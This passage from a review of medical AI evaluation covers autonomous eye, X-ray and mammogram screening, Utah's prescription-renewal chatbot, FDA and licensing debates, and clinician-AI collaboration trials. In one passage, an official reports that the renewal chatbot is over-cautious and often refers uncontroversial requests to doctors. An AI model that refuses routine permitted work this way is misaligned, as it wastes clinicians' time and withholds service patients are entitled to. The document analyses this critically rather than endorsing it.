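In a July 2026 critique, Sivanathan and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Atman Labs, argue that evaluations of medical AI tend to remove the patients who would reveal this weakness. Ferber and colleagues, for example, excluded patients with incomplete documentation. Staff screened out emergencies before Google's AMIE interviewed patients at a clinic, and the headline accuracy from a study of 1,094 telemedicine encounters covers only cases in which the system's confidence was high enough. Of 519 evaluations of language models in health care published up to early 2024, only 5% used real patient data.

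A small exclusion can hide a large share of the errors. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have clear symptoms and 100 do not, and that a system and a physician make the following errors:

| | Clear cases (900) | Unclear cases (100) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 45 errors (5%) | 40 errors (40%) | 85 |
| Physician | 72 errors (8%) | 25 errors (25%) | 97 |

A study that leaves out the unclear cases will report 95% accuracy for the system and miss nearly half of its errors. Including them lowers its accuracy only to 91.5%, which is still higher than the physician's overall. Only separate results for the unclear cases would show that those patients are better off with the physician.

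However, the physician's 25% in this table is an assumption. If physicians got 50% of the unclear cases wrong, the system would be the better choice for both groups. The critique shows that the usual evaluations are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but it does not show that physicians would do better.

The best evidence against this objection comes from studies of emergency patients. Brodeur and colleagues chose patients at random and used the unedited text of their hospital records. o1's lead over physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sparse information hurt AI more than physicians.

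MAI-DxO's results, published three months after the critique, support the same conclusion. The system was 83% accurate on the teaching cases and 80% accurate on the emergency admissions. Physicians scored 47% on the admissions, 33 points below the system. On the teaching cases, they trailed it by 47 or 61 points, depending on whether they had references. Teaching cases therefore seem to exaggerate AI's advantage, but it was still substantial on the emergency admissions.

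These results counter the objection that AI outperforms physicians only on neat, puzzle-like cases. They do not fully address the concern about patients with dangerous illnesses, because both studies used patients a doctor had admitted. The hardest task for a system working alone may be finding the one patient with a dangerous illness among many who can safely go home.

Sivanathan and colleagues also argue that the problem lies in how language models learn. Training rewards likely text and answers that people like, and neither goal reflects the fact that missing a brain haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. This is a reason for suspicion, but developers can add other goals. MAI-DxO already has a role for arguing against the leading diagnosis, and the structured interviews improved on the models' default behaviour. Whether such additions are enough is something to test,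 and the critique proposes how:

- Withhold facts from the system deliberately, and vary how many.
- Give missed dangerous diagnoses more weight, but count needless referrals too, so that a system cannot pass by sending everyone to hospital.
- Check that simulated patients behave like real ones, and that results with them predict results with real patients.

### From a better diagnosis to a safe decision

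Even a fair comparison on realistic cases would not show that a system can be trusted to work alone, because it would then have to do more than suggest diagnoses. On 143 published cases, o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time, but its first choice was correct only 52% of the time. A physician can consider the whole list, but a system that acted on its first choice would act on the wrong diagnosis in about a third of the cases where the correct one was on its list.

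A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee a good plan. In 23 cases, Doctorina put the correct diagnosis first, but reviewers rated its plan for tests or treatment below "good". This shows a limit of diagnostic accuracy as a measure more than a weakness in Doctorina, whose plans were better than the physicians' on average. Reviewers rated 7.3% of Doctorina's treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 26.3% of the physicians'.

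Average accuracy also gives a fatal error the same weight as a harmless one. Brodeur and colleagues checked separately for dangerous omissions in 18 teaching cases, measuring what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in each list of possible diagnoses. The median share for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for physicians. With so few cases, the model could be appreciably better or worse than physicians at including these diagnoses.

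The researchers also didn't analyse which emergency patients the model got wrong. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that its errors could be concentrated among elderly people, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. A hospital would need to know this before deciding which patients the system may handle alone.

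Brodeur himself says that the results do not justify replacing physicians, according to DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026). He and his colleagues call for trials in real care. Microsoft has arranged one with Beth Israel Deaconess to study MAI-DxO with patients in the emergency department and on the wards. If the treating physicians record their own diagnoses before they see the system's, and the researchers follow up the patients who go home, the trial could measure how the system compares with a physician who has examined the patient, a comparison that has been missing so far.

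## Systems that diagnose without a physician

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first medical software that makes a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. The software, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Other developers have since built software that clears X-rays and mammograms as normal, and some now want their software to diagnose patients with almost any complaint. The evidence is strongest for the narrowest of these tasks.

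### Screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR is meant for primary care clinics and for adults with diabetes who have no known retinopathy. It works as follows:

1. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision.
2. The software checks the quality of the photographs and asks for new ones if they are poor.
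3. If they are good enough, it reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. The clinic refers patients who do to an eye specialist and screens the others again in a year.
4. If the photographs are still too poor, the software gives no result, and the patient has to see a specialist anyway.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that makes a diagnosis from photographs of the retina. The trial recruited 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of photographing retinas and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, a specialist reading centre graded a wider set of photographs and a scan of the retina. The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a usable reference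 diagnosis.

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software refers | 173 | 65 |
| Software clears | 25 | 556 |

The software had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The study design was unusually good, because patients had the reference test whether or not the software flagged them, and they came from the kind of clinic that would use the software. But the researchers deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes, so retinopathy was more common than in an ordinary clinic. If 10% of patients had retinopathy and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, just over half of the referred patients would not need a referral, and about 13 of every 1,000 patients screened would go home with undetected disease.

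An AI eye exam can find more cases of diabetic retinopathy than referral to a specialist because more patients complete it, even though the specialist would probably miss fewer cases among the patients examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI exam at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all 81 in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 83 (22%) in the referral group. At those completion rates, software with 87% sensitivity would find 87 of every 100 cases, while a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22.

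But those 87 patients still need treatment. Only 16 of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result saw an eye specialist. A faster result may help a little. In a Rwandan trial of a different program (Mathenge et al., 2022), 51.5% of patients who got an immediate AI result followed up on their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

Conditions in ordinary clinics can also be worse than in trials. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's retinopathy software in Thai clinics, where it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted, often because the room was too bright for a good photograph. In its trial, IDx-DR gave no result for only 3.9% of patients. A high rejection rate sends many healthy people to a specialist who may be hours away, though it doesn't make the diagnoses less accurate.

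### Why eye screening suits a machine

This task avoids several problems that affect other classifiers. The photographs are taken routinely, whether or not a doctor suspects disease. The question has two possible answers, and experts can agree on which is right. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes another retinopathy model whose developers checked it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists, which gave each image one agreed answer. A language model answers a medical question with a paragraph, and there is no single correct paragraph to check it against.

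The disease also usually progresses slowly, so a patient whom the software wrongly clears has another chance to be diagnosed a year later. If the software's mistakes were independent from year to year, it would miss the same patient twice only 1.6% of the time (0.126 × 0.126). They probably aren't, because whatever made the damage hard to see this year may still be there next year. But the damage may also have become more obvious by then.

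A physician still diagnoses the diabetes, and another examines the patients whom IDx-DR refers. The patients it clears don't get a physician's judgement on retinopathy, and they may also miss the chance to have other eye diseases found. An eye specialist might notice glaucoma during the same examination, but IDx-DR doesn't check for it.

### Clearing X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions

Software that clears normal images without a human reader also leaves the rest to specialists. The number of diseased patients it misses depends largely on how many cases its users want it to clear.

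*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested software on the chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2021) did the same with mammograms from 9,581 Swedish women. Radiologists had already read all these images, so the studies estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the ones the software cleared.

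| Images | Cleared | Disease missed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 130 (8.5%) | 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including 1 of 617 with a critical finding |
| Mammograms, strict threshold | 1,829 (19%) | 0 of 68 cancers |
| Mammograms, looser threshold | 5,082 (53%) | 7 of 68 cancers |

The X-ray software missed less than 1% of the abnormal X-rays. The radiologists' original reports had missed about 28% of them, although some of those findings may have seemed too minor to mention. But the software missed so few because it cleared very few images, including only 120 of the 429 normal ones. And because most of the patients had something wrong with them, 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared (7.7%) were abnormal. That share would be much lower at a hospital where most X-rays are normal.

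The strict mammogram threshold missed no cancers, but the sample included only 68, so the true share missed could be as high as about 4%. At the looser threshold, six of the seven missed cancers were clearly visible to a radiologist. This is the most worrying result in the table, because the software's errors were not confined to cases that any reader would find hard. Newer software may well do better, but a study would have to show it. The counts of missed cancers also leave out those that the original radiologists missed.

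Skin cancer is harder to study in this way because nobody biopsies a lesion that looks harmless, so a hospital will learn of a missed melanoma only if the patient comes back or the hospital checks a cancer registry. DERM, a program from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions after a family doctor has looked at the lesion and referred the patient. It can clear patients without a dermatologist's review. In 2025, NICE, the body that advises England's health service on new technology, recommended its use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

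The chance of catching a mistake therefore varies between these uses. A doctor who ordered a chest X-ray for a patient's cough may order another test if the cough persists. A woman with a cleared mammogram usually has no symptoms and no appointment until the next screening round, often two or three years later. A missed-cancer rate that is acceptable for the X-ray may be too high for the mammogram.

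### The 1,094 primary care encounters

A primary care patient could have almost any illness, so a system that replaces the doctor cannot rely on one question and one standard photograph. Sivanathan and colleagues describe what they call the first large clinician-blinded study of an autonomous primary care system. In 1,094 encounters, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 96.3% of the time. "Clinician-blinded" presumably means that the clinicians did not see the AI's diagnosis and so could not have copied it.

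The 96.3% agreement applies only to encounters in which the system's confidence was above a threshold chosen in advance. Below the threshold, agreement was 87.0%, so disagreements were about three and a half times as common (13.0% compared with 3.7%). The threshold also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that were unrelated to the right one. This suggests that the system's confidence is a useful guide to when it should abstain. But a clinic would need to know how many of its patients fall below the threshold. If half did, overall agreement would be about 92%, and half the patients would still need a doctor.

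The study also included only visits about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis. This restriction is more serious than the confidence threshold because a clinic cannot know whether a visit meets it until somebody has assessed the patient. A woman who reports tiredness may have a simple iron deficiency or three problems at once, and the software has to handle her case before anyone knows which.

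The clinician's diagnosis was also the reference standard, so the study could not detect mistakes that the AI and the clinician shared.

A study of AMIE, Google's conversational system, had even more restrictions. AMIE interviewed 100 urgent care patients before their appointments. Each patient had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer, and a physician watched each conversation and could stop it. These precautions were sensible for a first test on real patients, but they mean that the results don't show how AMIE would perform alone.

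A system that works alone depends on the patient's account, which may be wrong. Sivanathan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers inserted a false detail into a case, such as a test result or a disease that does not exist. The models' answers built on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. On another benchmark, adding a plausible falsehood lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Few patients invent diseases, so the everyday risk is lower than these rates. But many patients say that their chest pain is "probably just stress", and a physician should sometimes disagree.

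Randomised trials could show whether patients do better or worse without a physician, but few exist. A review cited by Sivanathan and colleagues covered 4,609 studies of medical language models up to late 2025 and found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah allowed a chatbot to renew prescriptions without waiting for such trials. The company Doctronic launched it in January 2026 under the state's "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets officials waive laws for companies testing AI. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, describes the process. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient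 to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service.

In the first phase, doctors reviewed every renewal. The programme was still in that phase in July 2026, but the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

The state's medical licensing board learned about the programme from the news. In March, 11 of its members wrote to the state asking it to halt the programme. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, points out that the roughly 190 eligible drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reports that the state agencies refused to suspend the programme, citing safeguards in their agreement with the company. They did remove several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

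Doctronic's founders reply that the greater risk is a health system that cannot meet demand. This argument is reasonable if patients would run out of their medicine without automated renewals. It is weaker if they could have a short call with a doctor instead, and Doctronic already employs doctors who could make that call.

Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, says the chatbot has so far been too cautious, often referring uncontroversial requests to doctors. That wastes doctors' time, but it doesn't show that the chatbot refers the dangerous requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients should no longer take their drug, and the chatbot refers 200 patients to a doctor. It could be too cautious overall and still approve most of the 20. The state should therefore report what share of unsuitable renewals the chatbot caught. It could estimate this from the first phase, provided the reviewing doctors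 had enough information to recognise an unsuitable renewal themselves.

Utah has released some initial data, and Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026. As of July, the only publication about its technology was a paper by company scientists on a different task. They found that the system's diagnosis matched the doctor's in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations.

### How renewal differs from diagnosis

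When software renews a prescription, a physician has already examined the patient, diagnosed the disease and chosen the drug, and the software has to check whether anything has changed enough to stop renewing it. In the one-year acne pilot that Utah announced in October 2026, Nolla Health's app does much more of the work, including the diagnosis.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's decision before the software is used | Diagnosis and drug | None required |
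| Software's decision | Whether to renew | Diagnosis, severity and drug |
| Drugs | About 190 at first, including blood thinners | Eight, all applied to the skin |

The acne app has more independence, but its mistakes will usually do less harm. Renewing a blood thinner can kill a patient who has started to bleed internally, but if the app mistakes another skin condition for acne, the patient may get a cream that doesn't work or that irritates the skin. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the side effects of the eight drugs are limited to local irritation or dryness, according to TechSpot.

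The tasks are also less distinct than the table suggests. To renew a blood thinner safely, the software has to consider whether the patient might have an undiagnosed ulcer. So a renewal can require a diagnosis, and the patient may not know which symptoms matter.

The pilot's staged reviews may not reveal rare mistakes. If doctors find nothing seriously wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%. In the last stage, if the app wrote 500 prescriptions in a month and five were seriously wrong, a random check of 50 (the 10% minimum) would miss all five about 60% of the time. This schedule may be good enough for skin creams, but it would be a poor way to supervise the renewal of blood thinners.

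The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes the pilot as a limited waiver of rules, not an endorsement. The company may not suggest otherwise in its advertising.

### What the FDA allows

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support software mostly helps software that advises clinicians. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the main change. The FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules against some programs that give a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". The FDA did not define that phrase. It also issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

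The guidance does not give similar freedom to software that replaces the clinician, because the exemption from device regulation depends on a professional's review. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley notes, so software that reads eye images or X-rays cannot qualify even with a doctor present.

It is less clear whether a prescribing chatbot needs the FDA's permission. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical devices, while states regulate the people who practise medicine. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought FDA permission. Some experts think the company is doing something the FDA regulates. An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

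In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that writes text or creates images. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper assesses risk along two axes:

- What the software does. The four levels are giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy.
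- What happens if somebody relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe consequences.

The two Utah programmes show why both axes are useful. A rule based only on autonomy would rate the acne app as riskier, because it also makes the diagnosis. The second axis reflects that the blood thinners are more dangerous than the creams.

The paper also considers testing software somewhat as doctors are tested, with exams followed by supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The exams would be benchmarks. Developers would then confirm the results, for example by running the software silently alongside normal care, testing it with standardised patients, or conducting prospective studies. This two-step approach makes sense because performance can fall far between tests on written cases and use by members of the public.

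A more doubtful idea is to accept greater uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says that the FDA has suggested this trade-off but has been reluctant to make it. That reluctance is reasonable for autonomous diagnosis, because ordinary monitoring may miss ill patients whom the software cleared. The trade-off could work if the FDA required developers to give reference tests to a random sample of cleared patients.

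None of this is policy yet: FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* later counted more than 500 submissions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products.

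In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington says that formal policy could take months or years. It notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which leaves Doctronic's status unresolved. Some lawyers also doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

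### A licence for autonomous AI

Autonomous AI that does a doctor's job could be licensed like a doctor, as Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* in spring 2026. Axios reports that they consider the FDA's framework, built for drugs and devices, "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems". Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine.

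Emanuel also co-wrote a *JAMA* opinion piece in August arguing that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the piece adds that keeping humans in the loop may worsen outcomes. If it does, that would be a strong reason to create some legal route to autonomy. It would not show which systems should qualify, because a forecast about AI in general is not evidence about a particular product.

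A doctor's licence is also an awkward model for software. It lets the holder treat a wide range of patients and relies on the doctor to recognise which cases to refer. Language models have so far been poor at recognising when they have too little information, so a licence that broad would be hard to justify. A developer can also replace a model overnight, so the software in use may not be the software that passed the exams. A workable licence would probably have to name the software version, the task and the patients, which would make it much like the FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR.

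The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, presents a new policy in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* under which AI cannot hold a physician's licence. In June 2026, it also adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists conditions that the AMA wants the law to impose on AI for diagnosis and prescribing, including use at the direction of the treating physician and auditable data on safety and effectiveness.

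The first of these conditions would rule out both Utah programmes in their final stages, however good their results, whereas under the second their use would depend on the evidence. The AMA seems to favour relying on evidence in a later framework for AI agents, which Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, summarises as requiring AI to earn clinical authority. It isn't clear how much authority an AI could earn if it must always work under a physician's direction.

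Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to doctors' and other health workers' fears about their income. Doctors do have a financial interest, as do the companies that want to replace them. But those interests don't determine whether Smith's point about blood thinners and ulcers is right, and data from the renewal programme could test it.

### Who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis

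When a physician reviews an output and makes the final decision, an injured patient can hold the physician responsible. In autonomous use, no physician has made a decision about that patient. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association had already urged the FDA to set standards for how vendors and developers evaluate AI devices after release (AHA, 2025).

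The FDA can require a company to test and monitor its device, but state law mostly determines who compensates an injured patient. The AMA has proposed a framework for AI liability that calls for clear accountability. Some developers have already accepted responsibility, including the company behind IDx-DR, which has said that it stands behind the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. As a condition of the acne pilot, Utah bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Patients who suffer physical harm also keep their right to sue under any law that the agreement does not waive.

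The providers' argument is strongest for faults that only the developer could have found, such as a model that learned to recognise portable X-ray machines. Making developers liable also gives them a reason to look for missed cases that they might otherwise never hear about. But if a clinic uses eye-screening software on patients who already have symptoms, or ignores its referrals, the clinic has caused the harm, as has a hospital that sets a looser threshold than the maker recommends in order to clear more mammograms. A fair rule would make the developer liable for errors within the approved use and the clinic or hospital liable for departures from it. The approval would then need to state precisely which patients, images and thresholds it covers.

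## Classifiers used beside clinicians

Clinicians who use a classifier for advice can catch its mistakes, which seems safer than accepting its output as the diagnosis. But they also overturn correct outputs, so their review improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

### When a clinician improves on the machine

Suppose that the software is wrong about a share e of patients. The clinician corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct outputs. Review raises accuracy when

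c × e > w × (1 − e).

The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients if c is 40% and w is 5%.

| Software's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −5 |
| 20% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | +40 |

The clinician is equally skilled in both rows, but the less accurate software leaves more errors to find and fewer right answers to spoil. The clinician's corrections and mistakes cancel out when the software's error rate is w ÷ (c + w), which here is 5 ÷ 45, or about 11%. An upgrade that takes the error rate below this level can therefore turn a helpful clinician into a hindrance, even if the clinician does nothing differently.

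This calculation again treats all errors as equally bad. Missed cancers do more harm than many other errors, so review that mainly catches them can be worthwhile at a lower error rate. The value c includes only the errors that the clinician replaces with the right answer. A doctor who correctly rejects "pneumonia" may still settle on another wrong diagnosis.

Most trials measure neither c nor w. They compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who don't, which shows whether the software helps clinicians. A hospital choosing between advisory and autonomous use also needs to know whether clinicians using the software do better than the software alone.

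### Mammography in Sweden

The largest success for clinicians working with AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

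*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
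|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers in AusDoc's title is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, which is what the researchers had designed it to test.

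The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. The rates in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Finding the extra cancers early may save some women from worse disease later, but some might never have caused harm.

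The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. MASAI is strong evidence that software and one radiologist can replace two radiologists for most women. It cannot show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Primary care in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer fills in the patient's record. The officer still makes every decision, but the tool shows a green signal when it finds no concerns, a yellow one when it has advice the officer may open, and a red one when the officer must read a warning before continuing.

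*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers who had the tool with officers who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use it. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

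In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Reviewers again preferred the records of officers who had it, whose odds of making an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times those of the other officers. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

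The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Failure was so rare in both groups that even a real improvement in diagnosis would be hard to detect in two weeks. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a modest one.

The trial also provides rare evidence of how clinicians respond to good and bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232.

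These counts give a rough check on whether the officers' judgement improved on the advice. The officers ignored 232 alerts. Even if those included all 42 bad alerts and all 40 neutral ones, the other 150 would have been good advice, and the officers would have rejected more than three good alerts for every bad one. The experts also judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

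However, the experts worked from the same written record as the software. An officer who ignored a recommended test may have known that the patient could not afford it. Advice can also be appropriate without being important, so ignoring 150 good alerts would not necessarily harm 150 patients.

### Trials that also tested AI alone

In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), physicians with GPT-4 did not diagnose written cases significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, whose median score was 74%. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The trial made many researchers doubt that a physician with AI would outperform AI alone. A second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) tested decisions about patient care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper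 that proposes a benchmark for AI second opinions.

One explanation for the 2024 result was that physicians were unskilled at questioning a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using a version of GPT-4 that guided the conversation. The model compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and generated comments on where they differed. The 70 doctors worked on the same cases as in the 2024 trial and were scored the same way.

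| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The better design clearly helped, but clinicians working with the AI did not score measurably higher than the AI alone. Among clinicians who answered first, the AI's analysis raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

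The problem persisted with a newer model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 US generalist physicians to write care plans for difficult cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The physicians wrote better plans with AI but still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Their plans would have scored higher if they had added all its recommendations, and would also have outscored GPT-5.4 as they used it.

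This suggests that physicians and AI make different mistakes, which they must do to work well together. But the scoring may overstate how much good advice the physicians left out. The program that scored the plans often counted a step as missing if a physician had only implied it, and some physicians may have thought routine advice and follow-up were too obvious to write down.

Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that they, too, gave the AI's predictions too little weight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) summarises this finding.

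These experiments used written cases or stored images, so clinicians had little information that the classifier lacked. The results could therefore underestimate c for settings where clinicians see the patient in person.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own assessment would have been better. It lowers c, because clinicians approve errors they would otherwise have caught. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects against it. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of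 the cases.

Despite their training, physicians who received some flawed advice chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received error-free advice.

The results also give rough estimates of c and w. If both groups did equally well on cases with good advice, the physicians were right in about 60% of the cases with planted errors, so c is about 60%. They were wrong in about 10% of the cases with good advice, so w is about 10%. The break-even error rate would be 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%. On these figures, such physicians would improve a system that is wrong 20% of the time but worsen one that is wrong 5% of the time.

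The trial was small, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own errors. But the estimate shows that a clinician can reject most bad advice and still reduce the accuracy of a good system.

Explaining a classifier's output to clinicians may not help much. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations.

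People may also become less watchful as the software improves. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, calls this a vigilance decrement. A radiologist who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row may look less carefully at the next one. If so, c falls as errors become rare, and review of accurate software may provide much less protection than it is supposed to.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked how 389 radiologists at one US health system read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the AI's first year of use, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking properly. The study did not have an independent diagnosis for every scan, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

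Radiologists also varied widely around the average, with some rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all of them. A hospital that introduces AI with a radiologist's review therefore gets many different combinations of c and w, even though every radiologist uses the same software.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians need to be able to make a diagnosis without help to correct a classifier's error, and that ability may fade. The evidence that attracted the most attention comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can point out possible growths. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a decline in skill among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. The underlying study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered several centres but was observational, so another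 change over the same period could explain part of the decline.

Even a moderate loss of skill could erase the clinician's benefit. In the earlier example, where the software is wrong 20% of the time, the clinician adds 40 correct answers per 1,000 patients. If c fell from 40% to 20%, the clinician would correct 40 errors but introduce 40 new ones.

Clinicians can also learn from AI. At Penda, the share of visits in which the officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study by Korom and colleagues. The officers may have improved their practice, or they may have learned which words avoided an alert. Testing them without the tool would help show which happened.

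### When the clinician steers the machine

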